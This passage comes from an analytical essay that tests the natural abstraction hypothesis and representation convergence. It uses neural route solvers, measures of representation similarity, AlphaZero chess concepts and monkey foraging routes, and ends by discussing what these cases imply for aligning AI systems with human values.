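The theorem tolerates small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does it again. The two batches usually have the same majority, and knowing one majority leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

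When applied to route solvers, the guarantee covers only translation between learners that already make the same predictions, and does not establish what a learner will learn. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to be common in practice because such latents are compact and don't depend on any single input, but they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem.

Being a function of something is also a weak relation. An encrypted message determines the original, but someone without the key can't recover it. If a network preserves the coordinates of the points, its embeddings determine the hull, so the guarantee could hold for a solver in which no simple probe could find the hull. The guarantee therefore doesn't establish even readability, the second of the four levels.

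### Point sets

The following example applies Wentworth and Lorell's definition to layouts of points, which they don't discuss. In it, 100 points are divided at random into two halves of 50.

Suppose first that someone picks five centres anywhere in a unit square, then scatters a cluster of points around each with a standard deviation of 0.03 in each direction. Given the centres, the two halves are independent. Each half has about ten points per cluster, so their average locates the centre to within about 0.03/√10, or roughly 0.01. The cluster centres are therefore nearly a natural latent.

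They don't qualify exactly, because the two halves give slightly different estimates and so share only the approximate locations of the clusters. If we divide the square into strips 0.1 wide, the two estimates of a given centre fall in the same strip about nine times in ten. With narrower strips the estimates would match less often, and with wider ones we would lose more of the information the halves share.

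Suppose the points are drawn independently and uniformly from a fixed square, as in the training problems of AM, POMO and LEHD. The halves are then independent, so a latent that contains no information meets both conditions. By the main theorem, this empty latent determines every latent we could recover from both halves. So no informative latent can be natural here, whether it describes hulls, clusters or anything else about the layout.

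The hull also fails for a more specific reason. Each half contains only about six of the 12 or so hull points, and we can't work out the positions of the others from that half. Missing even one hull point changes the hull. The hull does meet the independence condition if we include which half each hull point belongs to, because the remaining points are then scattered independently inside it. But because the hull can't be recovered from each half alone, another learner's concepts aren't guaranteed to determine it.

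If the points still filled a square evenly, but the square's position and size varied from problem to problem, the region they fill would be approximately a natural latent, although their exact hull would not. The two halves of the points would be independent given the square. Each half would also be enough to locate the square closely, because among 50 points the one nearest each edge is on average only about 2 per cent of the side length away from it. This fits the suggestion that people use the general outside of the points and not the strict hull. In the solvers' problems, however, the square never changes, so they have nothing to infer.

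These answers depend on how we divide the points. In physics, a natural way to divide a system is by space, because things mainly affect what is near them. But if we divide the points here into the left and right sides of the square instead of two random halves, most cluster centres fail the recovery condition, because the points on the right give no information about a cluster on the far left.

### Adding the tour

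A solver is meant to find a short tour, not to model where points tend to fall. So perhaps the two parts should be the points and their shortest tour, with the tour written as a sequence of numbered points.

This gives a definite but disappointing answer, which is that the only natural latent is the tour itself or something equivalent to it. Leaving aside ties, the points determine the tour. If the points and the tour are independent given the latent, the latent must determine the tour by itself, because otherwise the points would still provide further information about it. The latent must also be recoverable from the tour, so the two are equivalent.

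The hull again fails, because the order of the shortest tour doesn't show which points are on the hull. In the five-point example, moving E from 4 cm to 7 cm above the bottom makes it a hull point, but the shortest tour is still A, B, C, E, D. We also can't infer how perfect solvers find the shortest tour from the fact that they all represent it. AM, POMO and LEHD often choose different tours, so they don't meet the theorem's requirement of equal predictions.

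We could instead divide the tour into the part already drawn and the part still to come, which meet at the current point and the starting point. Knowing these two points doesn't make the parts independent, because each part fills the area that the other leaves free. A natural latent would also need to include something like the frontier between the two areas. LEHD's decoder receives the current point, the starting point and the unvisited points at every step, so finding that it represents them would mostly reflect its design.

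None of this counts against the natural abstraction hypothesis, because a learner can acquire a concept because it is useful, even if it isn't a natural latent. But the hypothesis gives no reason to expect a hull feature in one of these solvers, so finding one would not confirm it either.

### Do large networks converge?

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from much larger networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one network processes images and another text. They suggested that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

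To test this, researchers give an image network a set of pictures and a language network the matching captions, then compare the two sets of embeddings. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap takes the ten other pictures with the embeddings most similar to each picture's, and counts how many of their captions are also among the ten most similar to that picture's caption. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities across all the pairs.

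Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score higher on similarity measures for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. With a fixed number of examples, longer embeddings produce higher scores on CKA, one such measure, even between unrelated networks. Depth also raises the scores. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which is higher by chance alone when there are more pairs of layers.

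To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and found the best match between layers again. Repeating this gave a threshold τ that unrelated data would rarely exceed. They then converted the real score T into

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

For example, a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17, while the same score with a threshold of 0.1 becomes 0.44.

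They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language networks, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language network's capability before and after the correction.

| Measure | What it compares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Which items are close | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

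More capable networks are therefore more alike in which items they place close together, but much of the apparent convergence in overall shape disappears. The distances between close items also don't match across networks. Gröger and colleagues propose a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on the same local neighbourhoods.

Two later papers dispute that conclusion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that nearest-neighbour overlap differs from CKA in two ways, because it is local and it ignores exact distances. To separate these, the researchers used a global measure that also ignores exact distances. They found each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counted the links that two networks' trees shared. After the same correction, this agreement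 also generally rose with capability. When the shared links also had to match in length, agreement weakened and the trend flattened, both locally and globally.

So networks may represent the same items as related, at more than one scale, even if the distances between items differ. However, the spanning tree is only partly a global measure, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Some of the agreement that You and colleagues found between trees must therefore come from the same local neighbourhoods.

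In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so the trend's disappearance doesn't prove that the global trend was never real. They consider global convergence an open question.

A more basic objection to all these measures is that similarity scores can't establish what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this argument, and adds that a stronger version of the hypothesis may require examining how networks use their representations in tasks. The same problem came up with the boundary features, where "on the hull" and "near the edge of the square" nearly coincide. Two solvers could agree perfectly on such a feature without either representing the hull.

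Applying these measures to route solvers would also need a different control. Every solver receives the coordinates, so nearby points may well have similar embeddings in any solver, even one with random weights. Shuffling the points would destroy this agreement between solvers, so the correction would count it as real convergence. A better baseline would be the overlap between solvers with random weights. If trained solvers overlapped more, the extra overlap would have to come from training.

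### One task, three solvers

AM, POMO and LEHD provide a small but direct test of convergence, because they solve the same problem and were trained on the same kind of layout. They are similar in some ways, as all three have information about near neighbours after very little attention, and their tours of evenly scattered points mostly keep hull order.

AM and POMO tend to choose the next point by sweeping round the layout, while LEHD looks ahead. Zhang and colleagues also plotted the embeddings each solver produces just before choosing a point. In LEHD, fewer than 20 of the 128 dimensions had large values, often in the tens, and they were the same dimensions in every problem. In AM and POMO, the values were spread over many dimensions, and none exceeded 4 in magnitude.

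This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. A network can store the same information in one number or spread it over many, and LEHD's output step, which is a single weighted sum, may lead the network to use only a few. The difference in how well probes predict the solvers' later choices is harder to explain this way.

LEHD also organises points by their role in the tour. Askari and colleagues compared embeddings from different problems at the same step, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings have the same direction.

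| Average similarity between problems | Current point | Starting point | Random unvisited point |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the encoder | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Decoder layer 1 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Decoder layer 2 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Decoder layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.38 |

By LEHD's fourth decoder layer, the current point has almost the same embedding in every problem, wherever it lies. Askari and colleagues suggest that LEHD uses this embedding as a fixed reference for evaluating the other points. Current location would be a very general concept, useful in any task that involves moving from place to place. But LEHD's design makes the concept easy to form, and the fixed embeddings of AM and POMO can't contain it.

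The architecture therefore limits which concepts a solver can have, and the task alone doesn't determine which of the remaining concepts it learns. This counts against a strong version of convergence, in which any learner that does a task well ends up with the same concepts. It is weaker evidence against the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns what happens as networks become more capable. LEHD is the best of the three solvers, especially on large problems, so AM and POMO might be early steps toward something like it. If so, the strongest solvers of 2026 should look ahead as LEHD does, even when their designs differ from LEHD's.

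### Why the same names turn up

There are at least three possible reasons why researchers describe people and solvers in the same terms. Any person or solver that does the task well may need to have a certain property. People and solvers may learn the same internal representation. Or researchers may be applying their shared vocabulary to both. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

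| Test | The task forces it | Learners share a representation | Analysts share a vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at tours from an exact solver | They have the property too | No prediction | Analysts describe them in the same words |
| Train better solvers | Their tours show the property more often | Their internal features become more alike | The names stay the same |
| Remove the hull from the problem | Hull order disappears | Hull features disappear | Analysts still report "boundary" features |
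| Ask people outside the field to name features | No prediction | They describe the same features | They use different descriptions |

The task itself is enough to explain hull order, the absence of crossings and the preference for near points. It also largely explains why tours finish one cluster before starting the next.

The task alone wouldn't explain a match in look-ahead between people and LEHD, since AM and POMO solve the same task largely without look-ahead. A shared vocabulary could still explain a match in the boundary and cluster features.

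Chess provides a more favourable case for shared representations. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) trained probes to predict many human chess concepts, such as which side has the more valuable pieces, from the program's internal values. Many of these concepts became easier to predict as training went on. This is stronger evidence than finding them only in a finished network, because it links them to learning the game. But the researchers chose the concepts in advance, so the result can't show how much of what AlphaZero learned falls outside their list.

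In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to be missing from human play, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then did better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. This suggests that people can learn at least some of the network's concepts that they don't already have, which is one of the weaker forms of convergence. The concepts' names don't matter for this test, because it measures whether people improve.

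A similar experiment would work for routes. An experimenter could show people half-finished tours in which one of LEHD's unnamed features is high at some points, and let them practise predicting LEHD's next choice. If they then predicted its choices on new layouts better than people who had practised with a feature from a random network, they would have learned something real about how LEHD chooses, whatever they called it.

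Wild monkeys seem at first to be another case of convergence. *Vervet monkeys use paths consistent with context‐specific spatial movement heuristics* reports 276 trips in which a single monkey visited all six feeding platforms. The monkeys used only 37 of the 720 possible routes, and 39.9 per cent of their trips matched a hull rule. When several monkeys competed for the food, the routes of dominant animals fitted a cluster strategy, while those of subordinates fitted the nearest-neighbour rule. The study suggests that people and monkeys either inherited these strategies from a common ancestor or evolved them separately because they work well.

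The evidence for the hull rule is thin, however, because most of the shortest routes also match it. One route from platform 5 makes up 30.8 per cent of all trips and more than three quarters of those that match the rule. Another route from platform 5 has the same length, 26.6 metres, but doesn't match the rule. The monkeys took the matching route about 85 times and the other three times.

This resembles MacGregor's test with two equally short tours, but it has a simpler explanation. The popular route goes to the nearest platform first, while the other begins with a longer walk. Both routes also visit the four outer platforms in their order round the hull, and differ only in direction and in when they visit one of the inner platforms. Two adult males made 254 of the 276 trips, so a habit of either one would have a large effect on the results. The monkeys' routes show that the task favours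 certain paths, but they provide little evidence of a shared concept of the hull.

Problems without a hull would help separate the explanations. In an asymmetric problem, such as one with one-way streets, the input may be just a table of distances with no map. Zhang and colleagues report that probes also recover useful information from a solver for such problems, and from a network that schedules jobs in a factory. Concepts such as "short next step" can still apply in these problems, where "hull" has no meaning. If the same features turned up in solvers for problems with and without a hull, they would be better candidates for general abstractions than features tied to the plane.

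Because an asymmetric solver differs from AM in its inputs as well as its task, a cleaner test would keep the square and the coordinates but let routes wrap around, so that a route leaving by the right edge re-enters on the left. Near neighbours, clusters and look-ahead would be as useful as before, but the hull would no longer constrain the shortest tour. The network would still need to take the edges of the square into account, because points near opposite edges would now be close together.

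Experimenters could then compare points at the same position in different layouts, some on the hull and some not. If a boundary feature distinguished hull points from the others in an ordinary solver but not in the wrap-around one, the ordinary solver probably learned about the hull because doing so helped with its task. If the features were similar in both solvers, they would more likely reflect the coordinates, and analysts who still called them "hull features" in the wrap-around solver would be supplying that interpretation themselves.

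### From routes to human values

Route planning differs greatly from the cases that matter most to alignment researchers. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about a physical world in which noise and chaos destroy most details before they can affect anything far away. A route solver, however, receives every coordinate exactly, and moving one point slightly can sometimes change the best order of many others. We therefore have less reason to expect a small summary to be enough, and a failure to converge on one would be only weak evidence against convergence on concepts like trees or cars.

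The solvers are also narrow. Their task doesn't require most of what people know about space, and they were trained on one kind of layout. A system that had to draw maps, follow directions and plan deliveries might need a concept of an outline that worked for all three, and it would have fewer chances to rely on a substitute such as distance from the edge of a fixed square. Human concepts also have to work across many tasks. We therefore expect more convergence among general systems than among route solvers, though we can't tell from the solvers how much more.

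The hypothesis may cover only part of human values. The things people care about, such as other people and their health, may be natural abstractions because they are stable parts of the world that many learners need to predict. But how much people care about each of them, and how they trade one off against another, are facts about people. A system could have an accurate concept of health and give it no weight. Even if concepts converged completely, designers would still have to connect the right ones to the system's goals.

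The route case does bear on values, because it shows how hard it is to check that a concept is shared. "Hull point" has an exact definition, a computer can label every example, and experimenters can change the layout however they like. Yet the published plots still don't show whether a boundary feature follows the hull or the edge of the square. People disagree about examples of concepts such as fairness or consent, and nobody can compute the right answer for a new case. A substitute that matches such a concept in training could go unnoticed for much longer, and the cases where the two differ may matter most.
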